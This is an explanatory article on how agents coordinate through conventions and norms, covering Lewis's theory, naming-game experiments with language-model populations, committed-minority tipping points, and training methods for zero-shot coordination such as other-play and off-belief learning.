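# How AI agents coordinate when they only partly know each other's rules

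## Conventions, norms and the gaps in what agents know about them

Agents that share work or resources rely on rules about who does what. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions to reach a goal, including people, companies and computer programs. Some shared rules are arbitrary, such as the side of the road on which a country drives. Others keep people from doing something that would benefit them, usually through the threat of a penalty. David Hume wrote about such rules in the eighteenth century and thought that property and promises grew out of convention. Since the 1960s, the main tool for studying them has been game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Software designers have adopted many of these ideas because, according to *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020), hard constraints alone cannot regulate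 programs that act with some autonomy, whereas a social rule also becomes part of an agent's own planning.

The theory is simplest when all agents know the rules, but real agents often have to act knowing only some of them or an outdated version.

### A coordination game

Suppose two companies share a pool of test machines, computers on which they try out new software before release. Each company has a scheduling agent, a program that books machines for its own jobs. Jobs sometimes pause, and then a machine stands idle. The two agents have a rule for this: once a machine has been idle for ten minutes, the other agent may take it. (The case is invented. To say that such a program "expects" or "believes" something is shorthand for saying that it has a model of the other agent and acts on what the model predicts.)

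The agents work in rounds, and every round contains at least one idle spell of ten to thirty minutes. Each agent earns 3 for the round if both apply the same waiting time, and 0 if they apply different ones, because their jobs then collide. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B applies ten minutes | B applies thirty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A applies ten minutes** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
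| **A applies thirty minutes** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Either agent can also stop sharing and work alone, which earns it 1 per round. That is its outside option.

In the table, ten minutes has no advantage over thirty. A longer wait wastes some machine time, a shorter one interrupts more jobs that were about to resume, and in this example the two effects balance. A rule can hold without this balance. Even if thirty minutes gave each agent only 2, the rule would hold once both had adopted it, because an agent that abandoned it alone would drop to 0.

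In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The table has two obvious equilibria, one where both agents wait ten minutes and one where both wait thirty. In a third, each agent picks one of the two waiting times at random with equal probability. They then match half the time and get an average payoff of 1.5, half of what they would get if both followed the same rule. Even two agents can find it hard to coordinate, because each wants to do whatever the other will do.

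If A thinks that B will apply ten minutes with probability *p*, then applying ten minutes earns A 3*p* on average and applying thirty earns 3(1 − *p*), so ten is better whenever *p* is above one half. An agent whose software is fixed at ten minutes has to compare sharing with the outside option, which earns 1. It should go on sharing only if 3*p* is more than 1, which means *p* must be above one third.

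The more agents lose when they fail to match each other's actions, the more they need to know about each other for a rule to survive. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gives a table in which the first of two actions yields 3 if the other agent also takes it and loses 26 if it doesn't, while the second yields 1 if the other agent also takes it and 0 if it doesn't. An agent should then choose the first action only if it is more than 90 per cent confident that the other will too. Lewis also imagines a millionaire who will divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him ten dollars, but who will keep the money if even one doesn't. In that case, Lewis would keep his ten dollars.

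### Lewis's conditions for a convention

Lewis was after a definition of convention that did not need anyone to have agreed to anything. On his first version of it, a regularity in the behaviour of a population, in some situation that keeps recurring, is a convention if and only if three conditions hold every time the situation comes up:

1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
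3. everyone prefers to conform provided that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity is one of its solutions.

Lewis uses "solution" for something slightly stronger than an equilibrium. Each agent must do strictly worse by switching alone, and no agent may wish that any other single agent had acted differently. He gives the example of people who all dress alike but would like to have a few badly dressed enemies to sneer at. They are in equilibrium because none of them wants to change clothes, but Lewis does not call the pattern a convention because they wish some of the others dressed differently.

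The ten-minute rule passes the test because both agents apply it, each expects the other to, and each would lose 3 by changing alone. Lewis's own best example comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. It became the practice for the original caller to ring back while the other person waited. The residents could instead have had the other person call back, or the older of the two. New residents heard about the practice from others or learned it from experience, and it lasted about a decade, until the system stopped cutting off calls.

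Lewis later tightened the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), the fuller version requires that the population could have followed some incompatible alternative instead (thirty minutes, in the example) and that all the conditions be common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the idea with a class whose students have each heard privately that the instructor will be late. Each student may think she is the only one who knows. When one of them says it aloud, everyone learns that the others know, though nobody learns anything new about the instructor.

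Common knowledge matters for machines because A applies the ten-minute rule only if it expects B to, and B applies it only if it expects A to. Each agent therefore has to work out what the other expects of it, what the other thinks it expects, and so on without end. Common knowledge of the rule settles all these expectations at once. Suppose instead that the two companies happened to install the rule separately, and neither agent has any information about the other's settings. They will coordinate perfectly until A has no work waiting and leaves a free machine alone for twenty minutes. B then can't tell whether A is following a ten-minute rule or a thirty-minute one.

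It is doubtful that real agents ever have common knowledge in the full sense. Lewis thought that people rarely hold expectations beyond about the fourth level ("I expect you to expect me to expect..."), and he later called the term "unfortunate" because what it describes need not be knowledge or even true. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have argued directly against making common knowledge a condition for convention. The core of Lewis's account has held up better. Cailin O'Connor's *Convention for One* (2026) identifies that core as the idea that a convention is an arbitrary solution to a coordination problem, and still treats the account as arguably the received view in philosophy. A further problem is how far private messages can produce common knowledge, which matters when agents must agree on the version of a rule.

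### Sanctions and norms

A sanction is a response that leaves a violator worse off, such as a fine, a rebuke, a refusal to help or exclusion from the group. Lewis thought conventions could hold without sanctions. Police will stop a driver on the wrong side of the road, but oncoming traffic is reason enough to stay on the correct side, and if everyone else changed sides, the driver would too, despite the police. The agents would likewise keep applying thirty minutes if the companies fined each of them 1 per round for doing so. Two agents already at thirty would then earn 2 each, and an agent that switched alone would still fall to 0. But Lewis's point holds only for modest penalties. A fine of more than 2 would end the arrangement, because each agent would then earn less than the 1 it gets by working alone.

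Other rules would collapse without enforcement. Suppose agents A and B take turns using a machine, and cleaning it after use takes one unit of effort but saves the next user two. If both clean, each comes out one unit ahead. But each agent saves a unit by leaving the mess, whatever the other does, and if neither cleans, neither gains anything. A sanction that outweighs the unit saved makes cleaning the better choice. Most social scientists have this kind of case in mind when they speak of norms. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) finds that the disciplines commonly understand a norm as concerning behaviour that a group collectively approves or disapproves of, and as enforced by sanctions, which may be as informal as gossip or ridicule.

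Researchers do not agree on how to define conventions and norms, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports that Robert Axelrod and James Coleman defined norms by the sanctions attached to them, while other researchers have described norms that carry none. On Bicchieri's own account, people follow a norm because they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it, with or without the threat of a sanction. Margaret Gilbert holds that conventions themselves are principles a group has accepted about how one ought to act. Lewis replied to worries of this sort that conventions tend to turn into norms, since people come to resent anyone who upsets an arrangement that suits everybody. Mellema and colleagues, who find "little consensus" on how to define a norm, describe such a change among pedestrians. At first, people keep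 right because it prevents collisions. Later they think it proper, and keep right even when walking home along an empty street in the middle of the night.

The stricter usage is more convenient for what follows. A *norm* sorts actions into permitted and forbidden and is enforced by sanctions. A *convention* is one of several workable patterns that each agent wants to follow as long as the others do. *Rule* covers both. The ten-minute rule begins as a convention and also becomes a norm once the agents treat early taking as forbidden and penalise it.

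An agent that gets a convention wrong can find out because its own payoff drops, but one that gets a norm wrong may gain from the mistake and will learn of it only if someone objects. Objecting usually leaves the objector worse off in some way, so each bystander has a reason to leave it to someone else.

### Four gaps

An agent's model of the rules can fall short in four ways.

**It may lack a rule altogether.** *B has never received the idle-machine rule and treats every machine as occupied until its holder releases it.* B cannot ask about the rule or assign it a probability, because the rule has never occurred to it. This kind of unawareness is also hard to model formally. In the standard models of knowledge, an agent that does not know something knows that it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998 that these models cannot represent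 unawareness even without that assumption, and Heifetz and colleagues proposed a different type of model in 2006.

**It may have the rule's scope wrong.** *B knows the ten-minute rule but also applies it to machines holding half-finished overnight jobs, which the companies meant to exempt.* Past practice often leaves scope open. Lewis imagines that he telephoned a friend yesterday, the line went dead, and he rang back. If the friend telephones him today and the line goes dead again, yesterday's precedent could mean either that Lewis calls back or that the original caller does. Written rules can also leave scope unclear. Mellema and colleagues point out that an electric bike can count as a bike under Dutch traffic law and still come under a different rule about helmets. An agent with this gap may behave correctly until an unusual case turns up.

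**An agent may be unsure whether the rule is in force**, meaning that most members of the group still follow it and expect each other to. *The ten-minute rule is still in the shared handbook, but B has seen machines stand idle for an hour without anyone taking them.* Gilbert's example is a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, which hardly anyone follows any more. She thinks the convention still exists, while Lewis's definition implies that it doesn't. By the test just given, it has lapsed. Two agents who apply that test to the same evidence can still disagree, because people differ over how many followers are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about Bicchieri's account, in which a person conforms once she believes that enough others do to meet her own threshold.

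**An agent may be wrong about what others believe.** Suppose both agents know the ten-minute rule, but B believes that A follows a thirty-minute rule. B's best response to a partner who waits thirty minutes is to wait thirty minutes too, so B's false belief causes a mismatch even though both agents know the same rule. Psychologists call the human version pluralistic ignorance, and it can lead a group to keep up a rule that no member privately wants. In a 1972 study by Robyn Dawes, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

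### Why a mismatch looks like a breach

Suppose A considers a machine free once a job has been paused for ten minutes, and B considers it free only after thirty. One of B's jobs pauses at 2:00, and B plans to resume it at 2:20. At 2:12, A takes the machine and starts its own job. When B returns, it finds its work gone and ends A's job to reclaim the machine. Both jobs are lost, and both agents earn 0. Each agent logs one violation by the other, because A took the machine eighteen minutes too early under B's rule, and under A's rule B removed a legitimate user from a machine B had given up.

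B sees what A did and when, but has to guess the rule A was following. Taking a machine after five idle minutes would break both rules, and taking one after thirty-five would break neither. The rules conflict only when a machine has been idle for between ten and thirty minutes, so without idle spells of that length the two agents could share machines for months and never discover that they disagreed. If A takes a machine at minute twelve, B can't tell from that whether A is honestly following a ten-minute rule or knows about the thirty minutes and is dishonestly ignoring them. A message from B stating its waiting time might be enough to correct an honest agent, but a dishonest one would already know it.

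## How a group of agents settles on a convention, and how a minority can overturn it

The two scheduling agents share a ten-minute rule because their companies installed it. A group can also arrive at a convention that nobody installed or proposed, through many meetings between pairs of agents that each try to match whoever they meet. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, explain why a software designer might want this. They imagine factory robots that can attach a new batch of parts with either of two widgets. Both widgets work equally well, but two robots that have used different ones need an extra conversion step to join their pieces. The widgets came out two years after the robots did, so the designer could not have told the robots which one to use. At most, the designer could have given them a general method for choosing between options they had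 tried.

### Choosing the action that has paid best

At each step in Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, two agents drawn at random from a group of *n* choose between the same two actions. Each earns 1 if they choose alike and loses 1 if they don't. An agent remembers which actions it took over some number of recent steps and what it earned from them. It does not need to know the payoff table, the size of the group or the identity of its partners. Under the *highest cumulative reward* rule, an agent switches to the other action if and only if that action has earned it more in total, over the steps it remembers, than its current action.

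Suppose many scheduling agents share the pool of machines, and one of them waits ten minutes. It meets another ten-minute agent and earns 1. Then it meets a thirty-minute agent and loses 1, so its total for ten minutes falls to 0. It has never tried thirty minutes, so its total for thirty is also 0, and it doesn't switch on a tie. When it meets a second thirty-minute agent, its ten-minute total falls to −1 and it switches to thirty.

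By this point the agent has met two partners who waited thirty minutes and one who waited ten, so copying the majority of its partners would have led to the same choice. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the two methods always agree when there are two actions. A success with ten minutes and a failure with thirty both mean that the partner waited ten minutes. The total for ten minus the total for thirty therefore equals the number of ten-minute partners minus the number of thirty-minute partners (here, −1 − 0 = 1 − 2).

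Majority copying also explains why the group converges. Suppose that, by chance, 55 of 100 agents wait ten minutes. Agents will then tend to meet more ten-minute partners than thirty-minute ones, so more of them switch to ten minutes than away from it, and the lead grows.

Bad luck could always reverse a small lead, so the proof relies instead on a rare run of coincidences. Agents remember only a limited number of steps, so two agents that use the same action could, by chance, keep meeting each other until all the others have forgotten everything. One of the two could then meet the others one by one and convert them. This is extremely unlikely in any given stretch of time, but its probability never falls below a fixed minimum above zero, so it will almost certainly happen if the group goes on for long enough, unless the group has already agreed in a more ordinary way. Once everyone uses the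 same action, every further meeting adds to that action's total, so the agents stay with it.

This guarantees a convention eventually, but the wait could be very long. Any rule that relies only on an agent's own experience needs at least roughly *n* log *n* steps for *n* agents, because until then some agents will probably not have met anyone. In simulations, the highest cumulative reward rule came close to that limit. When agents remembered the last 3*n* steps, all of them agreed within 3*n* log *n* steps. For 100 agents, that is about 1,400 steps (using the natural logarithm), or 28 meetings each.

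Forgetting old observations helped agents agree. In one set of trials with 100 agents, more than 85 per cent of the agents agreed within 800 steps in 3,010 of 4,000 trials when they remembered everything, and in 3,298 of 4,000 when they wiped their memory each time they changed action. Forgetting helps because old observations describe a group that has since changed, but an agent that remembers too little has too small a sample to rely on.

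The rule works much better for conventions than for norms. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that it also leads to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, the type of game in the cleaning example, but it was so slow there that they considered it useless for most practical purposes.

### The naming game

Most experiments on language models use a different model of the same process, in which agents have to agree on a name for something. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes the minimal version. Each agent keeps an initially empty list of words. At each step, a speaker and a hearer are picked at random. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list.

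Suppose three scheduling agents need a tag for machines that anyone may take. The table shows one way their first five rounds could go.

| Round | What happens | A's list | B's list | C's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents "free" and says it to B | free | free | (empty) |
| 2 | C invents "spare" and says it to A | free, spare | free | spare |
| 3 | A picks "free" and says it to B, who has it | free | free | spare |
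| 4 | B says "free" to C | free | free | spare, free |
| 5 | C picks "free" and says it to A, who has it | free | free | free |

After round 5 nothing can change, because no agent has another word to say. The outcome depended on luck, though. In round 3, A could just as well have said "spare". B would then have added it to its list, and "spare" would have been the only word that all three agents knew.

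Larger groups converge for a similar reason. Agents stop inventing words once everyone has at least one. A word that is on many lists is then more likely to be said and recognised, and each time it is, both agents delete every other word from their lists. An agent in this game does this after a single match, without counting successes and failures, whereas an agent that chooses by highest cumulative reward weighs the match against the rest of what it remembers.

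### Groups of language models

Ashery and colleagues then replaced these simple agents with large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. The four models they used, from 2023 and 2024, were Meta's Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A group usually consisted of 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

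Before each choice, an agent received a prompt with the rules and a record of its last five interactions, including both players' letters and the points. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a larger group. The researchers shuffled the list of letters every time so that agents could not match just by picking the first one.

With all four models, groups settled on a single letter, and all except the Llama-2 groups did so by population round 15. Ashery and colleagues use population rounds as their measure of time, and the length of a round grows with the size of the group. On this measure, groups of up to 200 agents converged at a similar speed. Groups that could choose from all 26 letters also converged.

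The groups did not settle on each letter equally often, however, partly because individual agents preferred some letters. Given the whole alphabet, a single Llama-3 agent with no memory strongly prefers A, and groups of such agents always settled on A. But groups also favoured one letter even when their members started with no preference. In a test with only the letters Q and M, Llama-3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 5,079 times in 10,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. Llama-3 agents started out choosing Q very slightly more often, but all 40 of their groups also settled on M.

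The researchers traced the bias in Llama-3.1 by looking at each agent's first few decisions. An agent that had matched its partner in the first interaction almost always repeated its letter, and one that had failed almost always switched. At this stage neither letter had an advantage. The difference appeared at the third interaction, in agents that had failed twice. Those that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 per cent of the time. Without a bias, agents with the reverse history, Q against M and then M against Q, would have chosen Q equally often, but they did so only 45 per cent of the time. Over the most common histories, M's share rose to 56 per cent. After that, agents met M more often than Q, and the group's tendency to amplify a lead increased M's advantage.

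Shoham and Tennenholtz ruled out this kind of bias by definition. They required that if the actions in an agent's history are renamed, its choices change only by the same renaming. The Llama agents break that requirement, but people would usually look for bias by testing a single agent with no history, which can't reveal the problem.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the options. Groups of Claude agents chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve. When the options were F and J instead of Q and M, Llama-3 groups chose F in only 24 of 40 runs.

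### How a committed minority can tip the group

The amplification that creates a convention can also destroy it if some agents persist with an alternative. As an illustration, suppose a large group of scheduling agents all wait ten minutes, and each ordinary agent copies the majority of its last five partners. Real agents may follow other rules. Some members then start waiting thirty minutes and never switch back. If a share *x* of the group waits thirty minutes, the chance that at least three of an agent's last five partners did so is 10*x*³(1 − *x*)² + 5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵.

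When 10 per cent of the agents are committed, each ordinary agent has a less than 1 per cent chance of switching, so the thirty-minute share rises only to about 11 per cent and stays there. When 25 per cent are committed, the chance is about 10 per cent, and the share rises to 33 per cent. This makes other agents more likely to switch, and over the next rounds of updating the share climbs to 40, 49, 61, 78 and 94 per cent. The tipping point in this example is about one committed agent in six.

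Ashery and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment with language models. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only successes with one letter, added committed agents that always played the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that could convert the rest. The table gives their results for Q and M, and how often groups without committed agents had settled on M.

| Model | Runs that settled on M | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
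|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 40 of 40 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40 of 40 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 36 of 40 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama-3.1 groups switched from Q to M without any committed agents, even though they began in complete agreement on Q. At the other extreme, it took two thirds of a Llama-2 group, a clear majority, to replace M. According to Ashery and colleagues, controlled experiments with people suggest a tipping point of about 25 per cent, and estimates from theoretical models range from 10 to 40 per cent. Claude comes close to the human figure, but AI models vary too widely for that figure to be a good guide to any particular one.

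The exact percentages deserve some caution. For three of the four models, the researchers counted a minority as large enough only if it converted the group within 30 population rounds, so a smaller one might have succeeded with more time. They also ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama-3. For anyone designing such a system, the bias towards M is probably the more important result, because it makes some conventions much easier to attack than others. How easy a convention is to attack depends on how the agents react to their histories, and they may all follow even a weak one perfectly until someone challenges it.

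### Had the models read about the game?

Papers on the naming game and other coordination games are probably in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may therefore have reproduced results from that data. To check whether models recognise the game, they gave the rules to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge on one answer.

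Barrie and Törnberg also object to how the simulation handles memory. They point out that its code makes agents narrow their options to the last word that matched. This mechanically raises the chance of matching on that word again, so Barrie and Törnberg consider it trivial that the agents repeat it.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the original study, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They defend the memory rule as a standard part of the naming game, and add that it works only within a pair. The result that needs explaining is agreement between pairs that have settled on different words, and agents make this harder when they hold on to their first successful word.

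Ashery and colleagues start from the same observation when they address training data. When they asked models whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. For a game against one player, the models recommend always repeating the first successful choice. If agents in a group did that, different pairs would get stuck on different letters and the group would never agree. But in the experiment, a Llama-3.1 agent that had matched on M and then met a partner who played Q switched to Q 84 per cent of the time. Ashery and colleagues also note that an agent which knew the textbook solution would keep an established convention, so committed minorities should fail. Such an agent would certainly not abandon a convention without being pushed, but Llama-3.1 groups did.

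The reply is convincing about the bias and the tipping points. It is hard to see what training text could make all 40 groups prefer M to Q, or make one model thirty times easier to tip than another. The reply is less convincing about convergence, because agents that have learned from training text to repeat what worked and copy their partner after a failure will tend to converge, whether or not they detect that they are in a group. Ashery and colleagues accept that a model might start with such a strategy, and say this would not be a problem. That seems right for studying how groups of these models behave, since deployed models are trained on the same text. It would be a problem if someone used the experiment to show how conventions arise among people who have never heard of game theory.

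Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found another way for a convention to form with little interaction. The benchmark includes a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. A convention counts as established when at least 95 per cent of the last 50 interactions match. At first, all agents saw the names in the same order. Copies of one model given the same list are likely to favour the same name, so they can match without influencing each other. When each agent received the names in its own random order, seven of eight models still formed conventions but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer formed them reliably.

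Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so this does not undermine their result, but it shows that a detail of the set-up can easily be mistaken for social behaviour. In the same benchmark, one model stopped forming conventions when each agent's character was described in a table instead of a sentence. Even so, of everything Bin Tareaf tested in twelve models, including cooperation, bargaining and punishment, the formation of conventions was the only finding rated robust in the benchmark.

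### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In all the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. Real systems usually restrict who talks to whom. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) tested the effect of such restrictions in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*. They arranged 16 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight different networks, in which each agent had three neighbours and played the naming game only with them. Four of the networks, which they call decentralised, had short paths between agents and few tight clusters. The other four, which they call centralised, had longer paths, more tight clusters, or both. They ran 432 simulations of 1,600 interactions each, with agents remembering their last two, five or ten interactions.

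| Network | Memory | Interactions until the group settled | Matching choices at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Here, a group has settled once the number of conventions in use stays close to its final level, even if that level is two or three. The centralised groups with long memories settled fastest because each cluster quickly adopted its own letter and kept it. Almost nine in ten meetings still ended in a match, since most meetings took place inside a cluster. Someone who monitored only the success rate could easily miss the split. The failures mainly involved the agents that linked different parts of a network. In each of the eight networks, these agents matched their partners less often than the rest did. A longer memory made this worse, presumably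 because they kept remembering partners who followed incompatible conventions.

These simulations also help to show whether agents follow the highest payoff or copy the majority. Shoham and Tennenholtz's model can't distinguish the two rules because they lead to the same choice when there are only two actions. With ten letters, they can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent has played P twice and both times met a partner who played J. An agent that follows payoffs has reason to avoid P but no reason to prefer J to the other eight letters, while an agent that copies the majority will play J. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with a rule of each kind, and the rule based on partners' recent choices fitted better at every memory length. They ran their simulations with only one model, but when they gave 240 of its decisions to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, both chose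 the same letter in more than 90% of cases.

In some systems, the network changes as the agents interact. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, studied groups of ten agents in which a controller chose the pairs for each round. One controller paired only agents that currently had similar preferences among the ten available labels. Once the preferences of two camps diverged, it stopped pairing their members with each other, and the camps became cliques.

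Saab and Abdallah ran this controller 189 times on groups of ten agents that mixed four small models. All ten agents gave the same label in the final round of 21 runs, but in no run did they do so throughout the last 20 rounds. The controller also left some agents without a partner for very long periods, and this, rather than its choice of partners, could have caused the split. To test this, the researchers kept the same participants in every round but paired them at random, and 31 runs ended in agreement. When they kept only the number of pairs and spread participation evenly, 78 did. Both the choice of partners and the exclusion of some agents had kept the groups divided, and exclusion seems to have mattered more.

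Random pairing helped only agents with some memory. With no record of past interactions, none of the 45 single-model groups reached agreement, even though any agent could meet any other. With a record of three or ten interactions, every group agreed at least briefly, and most still agreed in the final round. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B, whose groups ended in agreement in five of nine runs with a memory of three and in only one of nine with a memory of ten. Groups using a larger version of the same model ended in agreement every time.

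Together with the 1997 simulations, these results suggest that agents need some memory to form a convention, but that more memory can easily do harm. A memory of five interactions was enough for Ashery's groups of 24, while in the decentralised networks of 16 agents a memory of two worked better than five, so the results don't support a single best length.

### What the games leave out

Agents in these games know what they have to agree on. They see a list of all the possible answers, which an agent that lacks a rule altogether does not get. They also learn what their partner chose after every meeting.

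The agents in the games also have no conflicting interests, because any letter works as well as any other as long as everyone uses it. That would change if B's jobs often paused for twenty minutes, so that B earned more under a thirty-minute rule while A earned more under a ten-minute one. Each would then have a reason to hold out, like a committed minority, in the hope that the other would give in. Ashery and colleagues mention unequal payoffs as a subject for further work.

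Finally, agents in the naming game discover a mismatch quickly and lose only points. A mismatch between the two scheduling agents can stay hidden for months, and by then each has a long record of apparent successes that gives it reason not to change.

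## Working with a partner who learned different conventions

The agents in the naming game reached a convention by playing with one another, but companies that build agents separately often can't rely on that. Suppose each of the two companies trains its scheduling agent in a simulator with a copy of that agent as its partner, and the two agents first meet in the real pool. In every training run, the copies learn to match and earn 3 per round. Chance events early in the run decide whether they match on ten minutes or thirty, so agents from separate runs have only an even chance of matching when they meet.

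*Self-play* means training or testing an agent with the partners it learned with, usually copies of itself. *Cross-play* means testing it with agents from other training runs. The scheduling agents average 3 in self-play and 1.5 in cross-play. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers use this gap to judge whether agents rely on arbitrary conventions. The gap means little for agents that play badly even in self-play, since they would do about equally badly with anyone.

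### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without communicating. They score 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. An agent trained in self-play settles on one lever, so it always scores 1 with a copy of itself but matches a stranger only one time in ten.

If one of the levers pays only 0.9 and the other nine pay 1, agents trained together through self-play will never settle on the lower-paying lever, because they earn more by agreeing on any of the others. Strangers, however, have no way to agree on one of the other nine. If both pick one of those at random, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They earn 0.9, about eight times as much, if both pull the lower-paying lever.

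The same failure occurs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to play cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A hint identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meanings. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues found that agents trained by the methods of the time were unreliable with unfamiliar teammates. A year later, Hu and colleagues tested twelve self-play agents, which averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

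### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

One remedy is to train agents that don't need a convention. *Other-play*, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, does this by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1, or swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi. Let *J*(π¹, π²) be the average score when the two players follow policies π¹ and π², where a policy is a complete plan of what to do in each situation. Self-play looks for the policies with the highest *J*(π¹, π²). Other-play looks for the highest value of

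E[ *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn at random from all symmetries of the game,

which is the average score against a partner whose policy has gone through a random relabelling.

A policy of pulling lever 3, which pays 1, scores 1/9 on average, because a random relabelling can turn the partner's lever 3 into any of the nine levers that pay 1. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays 0.9, so pulling it scores 0.9. In Hanabi, the training program shuffles the colours separately for each player. A player then can't learn that a blue hint means "play your oldest card", because what it sees as blue may be red to its partner.

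Adding other-play to the original training method raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. An extra training task, in which agents predicted whether their cards were playable, raised it to 17.65 by itself, and the two together raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each type of agent, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

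Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance, and the partner's designers must have chosen the same method. Hu and colleagues prove that no other method would do better when both sides use other-play, provided that the labels mean nothing to either side. But other-play can't help when the good options are completely symmetric. Swapping ten and thirty minutes leaves the scheduling table unchanged, so every policy has an other-play score of 1.5, which the agents could get by guessing. Other-play also misses conventions that don't depend on a symmetry. One Hanabi agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't prevent that.

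Designers who agree on a method will still write different programs. To see whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of other-play for a cooperative game called Yokai, varying details such as the number of network layers. Half the versions failed to reach an adequate score even in self-play. Among the rest, agents from separate runs averaged 4.89 when paired with the same version and 4.85 when paired with a different one. For this method and game, at least, the differences in implementation barely affected how well these agents coordinated.

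*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that does not need a list of symmetries. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they had been chosen at random, but plans on the assumption that the partner will act sensibly from now on. A hint of "green" shows that a card is green even if the partner chose the hint at random, but a random hint carries no information about whether the card is playable. The agent therefore keeps the hint's literal content and ignores any hidden meaning.

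In a small test game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. Both earn 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5 points. Pairs that trained together (self-play) learned to use the light as a code and earned 10. But some training runs learned the opposite code from others, so when agents from different runs were paired (cross-play), about half the pairs lost 10.

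With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would earn him 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. For Alice, using the light is therefore worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the barrier, and the pair earns 5 even if Alice and Bob come from different training runs.

Designers can repeat the procedure to bring some conventions back. A level-2 agent interprets its partner's past actions as those of a level-1 agent, a level-3 agent as those of a level-2 agent, and so on. Every run should go through the same sequence, so the conventions no longer depend on chance. The table shows the average Hanabi scores that Hu and colleagues reported. In the last column, the partner is a program trained to imitate human players.

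| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, a team can score almost 21 points without any conventions. Scores are still lower with a partner that has its own conventions, as the last column shows. An off-belief agent does not adapt to such a partner during a game.

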